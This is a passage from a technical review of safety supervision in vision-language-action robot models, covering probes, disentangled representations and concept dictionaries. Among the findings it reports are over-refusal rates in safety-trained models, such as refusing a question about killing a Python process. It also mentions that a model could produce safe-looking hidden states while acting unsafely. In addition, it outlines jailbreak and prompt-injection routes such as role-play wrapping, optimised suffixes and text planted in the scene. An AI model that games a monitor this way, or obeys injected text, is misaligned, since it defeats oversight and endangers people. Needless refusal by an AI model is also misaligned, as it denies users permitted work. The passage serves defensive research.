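# Safety supervision of latent representations in vision-language-action robot models

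## What does a vision-language-action model represent, and why supervise it for safety?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "turn on the stove", and outputs robot actions. Most VLAs begin as a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it produces motor commands. A single VLA can replace the separate programs for perception, planning and control that robots traditionally ran.

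That sentence can be a step towards dinner or a way to hurt someone. The network computes long vectors of numbers between the camera input and the motor commands, called latent representations or hidden states. Researchers have tried to improve safety by training the network to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones, reading the vectors for signs of danger, and altering them when danger appears. Safety supervision means training or fitting with labels that mark inputs, states or actions as harmful. Whether it can work depends on what the hidden states contain, which depends on the model's design and training.

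### From camera image to movement

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, find that all modern VLAs have the same three parts: an image encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder, or action head. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a simple example, a 7-billion-parameter model with public weights, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Its encoder runs patches of the camera image through two pretrained vision networks, DINOv2 for spatial detail and SigLIP for meaning. A small projector then maps the result into the vector space that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. An image patch showing a stove and the word "stove" thus both become vectors in one sequence, and the backbone combines information from them at each layer.

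*ROCKET* (2026) reports that OpenVLA's backbone has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden vector. Every position in the sequence has such a vector at every layer, and a single camera view fills 256 positions. "The hidden state h" is therefore shorthand, and anyone who works with it has to pick a layer and a set of positions, and often averages over those positions.

OpenVLA uses its vocabulary to turn h into movement. Its developers divided the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least used entries in the Llama vocabulary with action tokens. At each step, the model generates seven tokens in sequence: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. This is slow, taking about a third of a second per action on the hardware used in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025). That paper's variant,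 OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the tokens with a small action head that maps the final layer's h directly to continuous numbers for eight future steps at once, a block called an action chunk. In simulation, the change made action generation 26 times faster.

The third much-studied model, π0.5, comes from the company Physical Intelligence and generates its chunks by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action in small steps. In training, engineers take a demonstrated chunk $A$, mix it with noise $\varepsilon$, and ask the action head for the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

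$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad v(A^{\tau}, \tau, h) \approx A - \varepsilon.$$

At run time the head starts from pure noise at $\tau = 0$ and follows its own predicted direction until $\tau = 1$. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of π0.5, used ten steps of size 0.1 and chunks of 50 actions. At the robot's top rate of 50 commands per second, one chunk covers a second of movement. The head in this family is an "action expert", a separate set of weights that attends to the backbone's activations as it removes the noise. The head therefore reads many vectors instead of a single h, and changing one may leave others that carry the same information untouched.

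*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on several embodiments (robot bodies with different joints, grippers and cameras) and on captions and questions from the web. The model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The newest commercial systems can do more. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), reported that Google DeepMind tested its Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks and that the model reached 96% success on a Mercedes-Benz production line. Safety research on hidden states has mostly used OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 because outsiders can download them and examine their internals.

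What ends up in h follows from the training loss. In behaviour cloning, the usual recipe, the network learns to make the demonstrated action $a_t$ likely, given the observations $o$ so far and the instruction $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\Big].$$

A robot hand turns a stove knob the same way whether the heat will cook dinner or burn a cat. This loss doesn't reward the network for distinguishing the two cases, so any difference between them in h probably comes from earlier training on text. Developers preserve what the model learned from that training to varying degrees, though they do so for performance. π0.5 keeps web data in its training mix. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a block on the training signal in π0.5's successor that stops the action expert from altering the rest of the model. *ScaleVLA* (2026), the largest of these models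 at 552 billion parameters, updates only the action head during flow-matching training and computes the backbone's features once in advance.

### A model that outputs only actions cannot decline

A chat model can refuse a request in text, its usual output. OpenVLA outputs seven action tokens per step, and no combination of them means "no". A command for zero movement keeps the arm still, but an observer cannot distinguish this from a stall, and the person who gave the instruction learns nothing from it. Training does not provide a way to refuse either, since robot datasets consist mainly of completed tasks.

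People therefore have to design a physical form for refusal. In *HazardArena*, a benchmark of dangerous household tasks, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated refusals as trajectories in which the arm starts on the harmless part of the task, approaches the work area, and returns to a safe home pose before the step that would be nearly irreversible. They mixed these one to one with ordinary demonstrations. They also tried a simpler alternative, an outside judge that replaces the policy's action with a command to hold still.

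Some newer systems do produce text, which complicates the picture. π0.5 in its full form first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then acts on it. Black and colleagues factor the model as

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the user's request and $\hat{\ell}$ the subtask. The actions depend on the request only through the subtask. One could presumably train the model to write a refusal at that point, but its actual training taught it to name the next useful step, and a subtask that reads "turn the stove knob" has already shed the cat. Google's current design puts the conversation in a separate model altogether: Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a planner that chats with people and hands the movement to whatever VLA sits below it. The planner can decline in words.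 The VLA below still carries out what reaches it.

Even when a robot can produce language, its words are not enough to establish whether its actions are safe. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier attacks on robots that exposed a mismatch between refusing in language and acting safely.

### Five sources of danger

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, built the cleanest test of purpose so far. They took ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen and varied only the reason given for each, keeping the act, objects and scene the same. In the harmless version of the stove task, the reason is to warm things up before cooking dinner. In the harmful versions, the reason involves a cat that likes to sit on the stovetop and could be burned. The other dangers in the table either need no harmful purpose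 in the instruction or hide it.

| Source of danger | With the stove | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful instruction | The speaker announces a wish to burn the cat's paws | In the instruction |
| Implied harm | The cat keeps settling on the stovetop, and the speaker would like her to unlearn the habit | In the instruction, once the reader works out the consequence |
| Scene hazard | A plain "turn on the stove", with a power bank lying on the burner | In the image |
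| Adversarially worded instruction | The harmful request comes wrapped in a role-play, or with a string of characters that a computer search produced | In the instruction, but in disguise |
| Unsafe motion | Maria's request, but the arm sweeps a full pan off the stove on its way to the knob | Only as the robot moves |

Implied harm is difficult to detect because it must be inferred from an instruction in which no single word is alarming. The camera may not help either, since the target, such as a cat, may not be in the room. People can still mostly recognize it, with some false alarms. Karne and Balaji tested this with two annotators who did not know which version of a request they were reading. The annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the implied cases and 10% of the harmless controls. The robots in the same study either carried on regardless of the stated purpose or failed for unrelated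 reasons.

In a scene hazard, by contrast, the instruction is harmless but the surroundings make it dangerous. HazardArena comes close to testing this with pairs of tasks that require the same motion, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. But the instruction changes along with the target, so the danger comes from the instruction and the objects together. A monitor that did well on those pairs might still miss a power bank that the instruction doesn't mention.

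VLAs inherit language models' vulnerability to adversarial wording. Li and colleagues list prompt injection, optimised suffixes and iterative rewording among the weaknesses that come with the backbone. Attackers can also place malicious text in the robot's surroundings, so that the evidence of the attack is in the image rather than the instruction. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which the vision system reads the text correctly but the model wrongly treats it as a command.

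Unsafe motion is the safety problem least related to language. A small error at one step changes the next camera picture, which can produce a larger error at the next step. π0.5 has little beneath it to catch such errors, because simple controllers track the model's targets without separate trajectory planning or collision detection. The earliest available warning is the action chunk itself, after the model computes it and before the robot executes it.

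### The vocabulary of measurement

Most attempts to find these dangers in h start with a probe, a small, usually linear classifier trained on hidden states while the network stays fixed. It converts a weighted sum of the values in h to a score between 0 and 1, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. For the stove, a good probe gives a score near 1 when the reason is the cat and near 0 when it is Maria's dinner. Karne and Balaji, for example, averaged h over the words of the instruction and trained probes to distinguish openly harmful requests from harmless ones. They held back one task for testing each time, so a probe tested on the stove task had never trained on it. The broader term, latent safety classifier, covers anything that takes hidden states and returns a risk score.

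A disentangled representation encodes different factors in separate parts. If h were disentangled for the stove task, one group of numbers would encode the knob and the turn, another would encode harmful intent, and swapping Maria for Mittens would change only the second group. Ordinary training does not guarantee this separation.

AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three harmful cat requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless dinner requests score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

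A working monitor also needs a threshold, which determines its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags as harmful. Karne and Balaji set one threshold so that a guard flagged one of 71 harmless robot instructions, a rate of 1.4%. At that rate, a household robot that takes 500 harmless instructions would stop wrongly about seven times. A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss most dangerous requests when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In that study, WildGuard, a classifier that reads only the text of a request, had an AUROC of 0.95 on implied harm but flagged only a third of the requests that implied harm at the threshold with the 1.4% false-positive rate.

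Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the robot or agent carries out. A robot that lights the stove in 19 of 20 cat requests has a rate of 95%. A low rate can also mean that the robot is clumsy. Chen and colleagues note that, on safety benchmarks in general, a policy that cannot perform a dangerous act looks safe until its skills improve.

### Where supervision can act, and why inside the model

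An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and check it from outside, with a text guard on the instruction, a VLM that judges the scene, or a filter on the motor commands. Liu and colleagues counted 61 defence studies for embodied agents up to August 2026 and found them especially concentrated on actions and runtime. Outside checks work on closed models, and an operator can replace one without retraining the robot. But a text guard receives no image, and it tends to respond to explicit wording. With thresholds tuned on chat, the three main guards in Karne and Balaji's test caught at least 92% of openly harmful requests and at most 6% of implied ones. A VLM judge receives the image but takes time to run. Chen and colleagues used one with 32 billion parameters, queried it at the start of a task and refreshed its output about every 20 steps. They found that the robot inherited the judge's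 blind spots.

First, supervision can shape the representation itself during training. The action head takes its information from h, so if training makes h distinguish the cat from the dinner, the action head can use that distinction when producing movement. No outside filter can provide this. Training h this way also adds little or no computation at run time. However, it requires labelled harmful data and retraining, and the model may learn something more superficial than intended. When Chen and colleagues added refusal trajectories to fine-tuning, the policy relied on surface patterns wherever the safe and unsafe versions of a task looked or sounded alike.

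Reading h takes less computation. The network already computes it, and a linear probe on one OpenVLA vector needs 4,096 multiplications, compared with roughly seven billion for every token that passes through the backbone. The vector can also combine words, image and joint positions, so one classifier could in principle cover harmful instructions, scene hazards and some unsafe motion. However, a probe can detect only information the model has retained, and robot training may weaken the signal for harmful intent. Models such as ScaleVLA also run the backbone only once per chunk, so a probe on it gets no new reading until the next chunk, even if the scene changes quickly.

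The remaining option is to edit either h, before the action head uses it, or the action that the head produces. An outside check on the instruction can only pass or block the whole request. An edit could in theory slow the arm near the cat, or weaken the harmful part of a request without affecting the robot's other skills. Weakening only the harmful part works only if it can be separated from the rest. If the numbers in h that encode "burn the cat" also encode "turn the knob", subtracting them would impair the robot's ability to make Maria's dinner.

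## How can training separate harmful intent from ordinary content?

If "burn the cat" and "turn the knob" share numbers in h, one remedy is to train the network to separate them. This is usually done by adding an encoder, a small network that takes h and returns two shorter vectors. The safety part, $z_s$, is meant to encode harm, and the content part, $z_c$, everything else the arm needs. The training losses have to force this split, because otherwise both vectors could hold the same information.

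Literature searches in December 2026 found no VLA trained to separate harmful intent from content in this way. The measured results on harmful requests come from language models, and the closest robot work separates movement from scenery.

### Four losses on a matched pair

The most useful training example is a matched pair, two inputs that differ only in the factor of interest. Karne and Balaji built such pairs for testing, but the same construction would work for training. Take one kitchen, one camera image and one command to turn on the stove. In one version the reason is Maria's dinner, and the harm label is $y = 0$. In the other the reason is the cat, and $y = 1$. The recorded movement $a$ is the same knob turn in both. The combined loss is

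$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(a, z_c) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(y, z_s) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}(z_s, z_c, y) + \lambda_3\,\lVert h - D(z_s, z_c)\rVert^2 .$$

The task loss is the error of an action head that predicts the movement from $z_c$. The harm loss is the error of a classifier that predicts the label from $z_s$. The separation penalty grows when harm information shows up in $z_c$. The last term is the error of a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the original $h$ from $z_c$ and $z_s$. Engineers choose the weights $\lambda$.

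Suppose h had only two numbers, (1.0, 0.2) for the dinner request and (1.3, 0.8) for the cat request. The obvious split uses the first number as $z_c$ and the second as $z_s$. A classifier on $z_s$ with $p = \sigma(10(z_s - 0.5))$ then gives 0.05 for dinner and 0.95 for the cat. But $z_c$ is 1.0 in one case and 1.3 in the other, so it still carries information about harm. A better encoder computes $z_c = h_1 - 0.5\,h_2$, which is 0.9 for both requests, so an action head that reads only $z_c$ produces the same knob turn for both. No information is lost, because the decoder can recover the first number as $z_c + 0.5\,z_s$.

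Dropping any one term lets the model minimize the loss without learning the intended representation. With no task loss, $z_c$ can be zero for every input, which satisfies the separation penalty perfectly. With no reconstruction term, the encoder can discard anything the training movements didn't require, such as the position of a cup that matters only in some later task. Even the full formula has no term that keeps content out of $z_s$, so designers usually make $z_s$ very small.

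The separation penalty comes in two main forms. An orthogonality penalty pushes the squared inner product of the two vectors towards zero. It takes little compute, but it is weak. For example, if the dinner request gives $z_s = (1, 0)$ and $z_c = (0, 1)$, and the cat example gives $z_s = (-1, 0)$ and $z_c = (0, -1)$, the vectors are at right angles in both cases and the penalty is zero, yet either vector alone reveals the label.

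An adversarial penalty instead trains a second classifier to predict harm from $z_c$, while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. Gradient reversal implements this by flipping the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder. On balanced pairs, the classifier's loss should settle near $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss from giving each label a probability of one half. The penalty removes only information that this classifier can use, so a stronger one trained later may still recover the label.

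The task loss rewards a correct knob turn even for the cat request because $z_c$ is meant to encode how to turn the knob. A later step that reads $z_s$ determines whether the robot does so. If engineers want the action head itself to produce a withdrawal for the cat request, they have to give it $z_s$ as well, because it cannot predict two different movements from a $z_c$ that is identical for both requests.

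### Why the data must show which factor is which

Could the network discover the split on its own, from a large enough pile of unlabelled hidden states? Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that it cannot, unless someone builds in assumptions about the model and the data. The idea fits in two dimensions. Let harm be $z_1$ and content $z_2$, two independent numbers that each follow a standard bell curve. Now mix them:

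$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The mixed numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow standard normal distributions. A decoder can undo the mixing, so it rebuilds every $h$ as well from the mixed numbers as from the originals. Any loss that measures only reconstruction and independence therefore gives both versions the same score, although $u_1$ and $u_2$ are each half harm and half content. More data won't help distinguish the two versions, but a harm label will, because $z_1$ predicts the label better than either mixture does.

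Paired examples can partly replace labels. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) build one set of pairs that share factor A but differ in factor B, and another set that share B but differ in A. They call the method self-supervised because its loss uses no harm labels. Whoever writes the pairs still has to know which factor each pair shares, so constructing the data still requires supervision.

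Both sets of pairs matter for a robot. Pairs with the same act but different reasons, such as lighting the stove to cook or to hurt the cat, teach the encoder to leave intent out of $z_c$. The other pairs keep the malicious intent but change the act, from lighting the stove to shutting a drawer on the cat's tail, which teaches the encoder to produce a similar $z_s$ for both. Without them, $z_s$ could learn to detect hot stoves with cats nearby instead of malice. Some harmless examples also need to involve cats ("turn on the stove, I'm boiling some chicken for her"), or the classifier may treat any mention of a cat as a sign of harm.

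Training labels can mark whether a request is harmful or whether a well-behaved model refuses it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that language models represent harmfulness and refusal along distinct directions in h. Pushing h along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse, work by weakening the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place. A $z_s$ trained on refusals could therefore fail to detect those attacks, which is a good reason to train it on harmfulness labels.

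### When harm lies in a combination

The reason for lighting a stove does not affect how to turn the knob, so an encoder can remove that reason from $z_c$ with little loss. Many physical dangers are different because they come from combining ordinary things. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives gasoline on a stove as an example of an unsafe act, though a gasoline can in a garage and a lit burner under a pan are both ordinary.

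Suppose that half of a robot's training scenes contain gasoline and half contain a lit stove, independently, so that a quarter contain both and are dangerous. The chance of danger is 25% overall, but 50% when gasoline is present and zero when it is absent. If $z_c$ records whether gasoline is present, it carries information about harm. The same is true of the flame. An adversarial penalty strong enough to remove all harm information from $z_c$ would therefore remove information about both the gasoline and the flame, which the robot needs, for example, to avoid knocking one into the other.

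Farzam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for text. They split a prompt into its goal (what the user wants done) and its framing (the story around it, such as a film script that requires instructions for cheating in an exam). The two can't be fully independent, because not every pairing of goal and framing makes a coherent prompt. The researchers therefore aim for "controlled leakage". They penalize the average squared inner product of the goal and framing vectors, $\mathbb{E}[\langle v_g, v_f\rangle^2]$, and tune the penalty's weight to reduce the overlap without eliminating it.

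The rest of their loss follows the general recipe, with pairs in place of the classifier. For each prompt $i$ and a partner $i^+$ with the same goal, the goal part of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_{i^+}/\tau)}{\exp(v_i \cdot v_{i^+}/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(v_i \cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

where $j$ runs over prompts with other goals and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. It falls as partners move together and strangers move apart. A matching loss acts on the framing vectors, and a reconstruction term and gradient reversal complete the set. To get the data, Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite known jailbreaks and harmless prompts with new goals or new framings. That produced 6,269 prompts and more than 86,000 pairs of each kind. The language model stays frozen, and training the two small heads takes a few hours on one GPU.

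The separation was modest. In Llama-3-8B, the goal accounts for 37% of the variation in the goal vector, but it also accounts for 18% of the variation in the framing vector, almost as much as the 22% that framing accounts for. The separation was somewhat cleaner in Qwen3-4B, where framing accounts for 29% of the variation in the framing vector and the goal accounts for 20%.

Even so, the framing vector was useful. Farzam and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts to measure the normal range of harmless framings, then flagged anything past the 95th percentile. When they also picked the best layer for each model, accuracy on their own prompts ranged from 74% to 94% across eight language models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier hidden-state detector. But a 95th-percentile threshold flags about 5% of harmless prompts by design, which would mean 25 needless stops in 500 harmless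 instructions. The method also detects disguise rather than harm. It might well catch a cat-burning request wrapped in a role-play, but it would probably miss a plain remark that the cat should unlearn a habit, because such a remark disguises very little.

### Labelling one part does not clean the other

Shu, Li and Li (2025) supervise the safety part much more heavily in *LatentGuard*. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on harmful prompts paired with reasoned refusals and harmless prompts paired with reasoned answers. They then trained a variational autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layers. An autoencoder compresses a vector and rebuilds it. The variational kind encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point, which keeps the compressed space smooth enough to edit.

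The compressed vector has 52 labelled numbers and 2,000 unlabelled ones. Of the labelled numbers, 30 stand for topics such as violence, 21 for attack techniques and one for harmlessness. The labels came from a commercial firewall product. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

where the last term pulls the clouds towards a standard bell curve. To force a refusal, the method sets the attack numbers high and the harmlessness number low, decodes the result and puts it back into the language model in place of the original activations. To protect a harmless request, it does the reverse.

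| Prompts | Refused by original model | After fine-tuning | After editing, at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.0% | 41.4% | 0.0% |
| Openly harmful (AdvBench) | 3.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Adaptive attacks | 2.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 0.7% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Disguise and reconstruction | 0.0% | 91.4% | 99.2% |

Most of the gain in safety came from the fine-tuning, before the split existed. Fine-tuning also caused the 41.4% of needless refusals that the editing then removed. The last column uses the best layer and strength for each kind of prompt, but a robot has to run on one setting. Editing layer 17 at a strength of 2.5 raised refusals of adaptive attacks to 98% but cut refusals of persuasive rewording to 61%, from 79% with no editing. The robot would also have to decide whether to push towards refusal or acceptance, and these refusal rates do not measure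 how often it would choose wrongly.

Shu and colleagues leave out the general recipe's separation penalty. Their labels train the 52 numbers to encode harm, but no loss term keeps that information out of the other 2,000, so an edit to the labelled part may leave a second copy untouched. The labels also have limits. One of the paper's attack prompts asks, in the language of accident prevention, which situations most often make elderly people fall downstairs. The fine-tuned model answered it, and the edited model refused it as a veiled attempt to cause harm, though a carer might send the same words.

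At the other extreme, $z_s$ can be a single bit. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, inserted a safety bit halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They first trained an encoder to set the bit, using 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts. They then froze the encoder and trained the upper layers to respond according to the bit, using 9,000 harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful answer for when the bit is 1 and a stock refusal for when it is 0. These pairs reverse the stove example, because the request stays fixed and the response changes. Only the bit can explain the difference between the two responses, so the model has to learn to use it.

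The bit worked almost perfectly as a switch between refusing and answering. XSTest contains 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, which often share alarming words. When the bit was set to 0 by hand, the model refused every prompt. When it was set to 1, the model gave helpful answers to 95% of the harmless prompts, about the same as the original model.

When the encoder set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of harmful prompts but answered only about 32% of harmless ones. It even refused a routine programming question about how to kill a Python process. The average success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 24% to about 2%, but one type, which adds a string of text to the end of a request, still succeeded about one time in five on the hardest question set. With ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers, that attack succeeded 6% of the time. The bottleneck also lowered accuracy on grade-school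 mathematics from 36% to 24%.

Safe Transformer also has other bits that are supposed to carry meaning, which would make them $z_c$. But the model draws them at random when it runs, so they carry no information about the prompt to the upper layers. Feng and colleagues found that changing them altered the wording of a poem about spring but never the model's answer about the capital of France. The ordinary hidden states bypass the bottleneck and carry both the real content and the harm information. With the safety bit forced to "safe", the model still refused 39% of the harmful prompts, close to the original model's 42%. The training produced a reliable switch but left harm and content about as mixed as before in the rest of the representation.

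### Moving harmful requests apart without a split

Training can also move harmful and harmless cases into different regions of h without splitting h into parts. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may work through a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, so Luo and colleagues wanted the reasoning to be safe too.

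They took the hidden state at the last reasoning token, projected it onto a sphere as a vector $z$, and labelled each piece of reasoning safe, unsafe or "rethink", for cases that are not clearly harmful but need another look. Each label has a centre $\mu$ on the sphere. For safe reasoning, the main loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \eta - z\cdot\mu_{\text{safe}} + z\cdot\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

which reaches zero once $z$ is closer to the safe centre than to the unsafe one by a margin $\eta$. Other terms pull together paraphrases of the same reasoning and train a scorer that turns $z$ into a probability of safety.

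Reinforcement learning then uses this map to reward the model when its hidden state lies near the safe centre, when an outside judge rates the final answer safe, and when the two assessments agree. The agreement reward is $1 - |p_z - p_y|$, where $p_z$ is the safety probability read from the hidden state and $p_y$ is the judge's. If the hidden state during reasoning scores 0.20 and the judge scores the final refusal 0.95, the agreement reward is only 0.25.

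On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Luo and colleagues' method reduced the average harm score over reasoning and answers on two jailbreak benchmarks from 0.524 to 0.099, compared with 0.130 for the best of six competing methods. Performance on mathematics and code rose slightly. Without the contrastive stage, the harm score was 0.423. This difference overstates the contribution of the rearranged space, because two of the three rewards depend on that space and were removed too. Luo and colleagues also found that training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse too much, so they added harmless prompts. However, their main comparisons don't include a refusal rate for harmless requests.

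Luo and colleagues offer a proof that the agreement reward rules out models with safe answers and unsafe reasoning. The proof assumes that training can change the final hidden state without changing the model's text. Under that assumption, a model could also earn the reward by moving its hidden state into the safe region without changing its reasoning. The measured drop in harmful text is better evidence that this mostly didn't happen than the proof is. In a VLA, the equivalent check would have to measure the robot's movements, because a robot could learn to produce a safe-looking hidden state and still take an unsafe action, such as lighting the stove.

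### What a robot version would need

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IGRD*, come closest to training a VLA to separate intent from other content, though by "intent" they mean the intended movement, such as "move forward, grasp", not harmful intent. They wanted robots to learn from videos of human hands, but a representation of the movement also picks up the kitchen, the lighting and the look of the hand.

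Their training separates the two in stages. A network sees one video frame and has to predict a later one. At first it also gets a written description of the movement, drawn from eight labels such as "move left" and "release", so the code it learns only has to capture everything else: background, lighting and so on. Xia and colleagues then freeze the codebook for that scene code, take the description away and add a second code. To predict the later frame, the second code must supply the movement. A penalty on every correlation between the two codes discourages overlap:

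$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{D_s D_a}\left\lVert \frac{1}{B}\,\tilde{S}^{\top}\tilde{A}\right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\tilde S$ and $\tilde A$ hold the standardised scene and movement codes for a batch of $B$ examples, and $D_s$ and $D_a$ are their lengths. This catches the leak in which two vectors stay at right angles but flip sign together. It still misses relationships that are not linear.

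A VLA trained to predict the movement code succeeded on 91.3% of simulated tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tests. When Xia and colleagues removed parts of the method one after another, success fell to 89.6% without the written movement labels as an intermediate output of the VLA, to 87.7% without the correlation penalty as well, and to 71.1% without the guided split. On a real robot, across 12 tasks with 20 trials each, the full method succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 70% for UniVLA, an earlier attempt at the same separation. These results show that a split can help a VLA perform tasks. Most of the benefit came from the labelled stages and little from the penalty, much as Locatello's result would suggest.

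A safety version could not simply copy this division, because IGRD treats the scene as noise, and the scene can contain the danger, such as a power bank on the burner. The harm label would have to depend on the image, the instruction and the planned movement together, and each source of danger would need its own kind of training pair.

Training pairs for implied harm are easy to make because robot datasets already contain recorded movements with instructions. A language model could write a harmless and a harmful reason for each movement, with no new robot recordings. People would have to check the labels, and they will sometimes disagree. Pairs for scene hazards need new images, such as one with a power bank on a burner and another with it on the counter.

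Training a model to separate unsafe motion from ordinary motion requires pairs of trajectories that are identical up to the dangerous moment. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) generates similar pairs in simulation for robot agents that run on a VLM. When the agent breaks a safety rule, the method rewinds to the step that caused the violation, prompts the agent for a safe alternative, and trains it on both branches. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, the trained agent had about ten times as many safe successes as the untrained one. The method trains the agent's choice of action and does not split h, but its pairs would suit a loss that splits h. Real events can't be rewound, so such data will probably come from simulators for some time.

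The task loss would be the VLA's ordinary training loss, with the action head reading $z_c$. In a version with a safety bit, the refusals that Chen and colleagues recorded, in which the arm withdraws to a safe pose, could replace Safe Transformer's stock sentences. The same camera image and request would appear once with the normal movement and once with the withdrawal, and the bit would determine which one the model produces. *RationalVLA* (2025) already has a roughly similar component. Its language model can produce either a token whose hidden state guides the movement or a token that rejects the instruction as defective in the current scene. But a defective instruction need not be harmful, so learning to reject requests for a missing cup does not teach the model to recognize harmful requests.

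Any of these designs must also stop information from bypassing the split. Safe Transformer's upper layers still receive the ordinary hidden states. IGRD's action decoder gets the current camera image and the robot's joint positions alongside the movement code, and π0.5's action expert attends to many of the backbone's vectors. An action head with such a bypass can learn to ignore $z_s$, and the harm classifier would still score well while the arm carried out harmful instructions.

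## Can a dictionary of concepts find and weaken harmful components in a robot model?

Engineers can also look for harmful components in a network's hidden states without changing the network. Wen, Yang and colleagues describe their method for this, SAFE-Dict, in *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models*. SAFE-Dict gives each listed concept, such as gasoline or a knife, a direction in the hidden state h. For each request, it measures how much of each direction h contains and shrinks the dangerous components if their total is too high.

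Wen and colleagues argue that a dictionary of concepts suits robots better than chatbots. Physics limits what a robot arm can do, so the list of dangerous concepts should be short, whereas a chatbot can discuss any topic.

### Building the dictionary

The dictionary's concepts come from the robot's training data. For each image and instruction, a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, names up to ten things that matter for the task. Most are objects, such as a bowl or a drawer, but the prompt also allows a short phrase when the modifier affects safety, such as "lit stove" or "poisoned mug". The prompt excludes abstract ideas, so the dictionary has no entry for malice. The default dictionary holds 128 concepts.

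A language model, Qwen-3, then writes robot instructions involving each concept, 40 per concept by default. The instructions for gasoline include refuelling a lawnmower and taking a sealed can to a maintenance area. Qwen-3 also gives each concept a harm weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Its prompt includes example weights of 0.02 for a paper towel, 0.65 for scissors and 0.85 for a bottle of bleach.

SAFE-Dict runs each sentence through the robot model together with an image and records h at the last decoder layer. For each concept, it takes the first principal component of the recorded vectors, the direction along which they vary most, as the concept's direction, $u$.

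Whether that direction really means "gasoline" depends on what one subtracts from the vectors first. Suppose the hidden state for a gasoline sentence is

$$h = m + g + v,$$

where $m$ is common to all robot instructions, $g$ comes from gasoline, and $v$ varies from sentence to sentence. Let $m$ have length 10 and $g$ length 1, at right angles. If one subtracts nothing, the first component points roughly along $m + g$, which is nearly all $m$. The directions for gasoline and bowl would then have a cosine similarity of about 100/101, or 0.99, and the method could hardly tell them apart.

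Standard PCA subtracts the average of the data, here the gasoline sentences. That removes $m$, but it also removes $g$, because every sentence is about gasoline. The first component then describes how the sentences differ, for example in whether the gasoline is poured or carried. Subtracting the average over the sentences for all concepts is better, because it removes $m$ and keeps most of $g$.

Wen and colleagues do not make clear which of these they did. Their method section mentions only PCA. Their appendix uses the matrix $\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$, with no average subtracted. Their proof that PCA recovers the right directions does not include a shared part $m$. The published algorithm has an optional step that standardises h when the robot runs, but no such step for building the dictionary.

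The directions seem to track their concepts in practice. Wen and colleagues ranked held-out episodes by the size of a concept's coefficient and checked the top ten. On average, 88% matched the concept, compared with 26% for random directions. Dictionaries built from differently phrased sentences performed almost equally well, with attack success rates of 8.1% and 8.7%. Both results would be surprising if the directions were mostly $m$.

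### Finding and shrinking the harmful part

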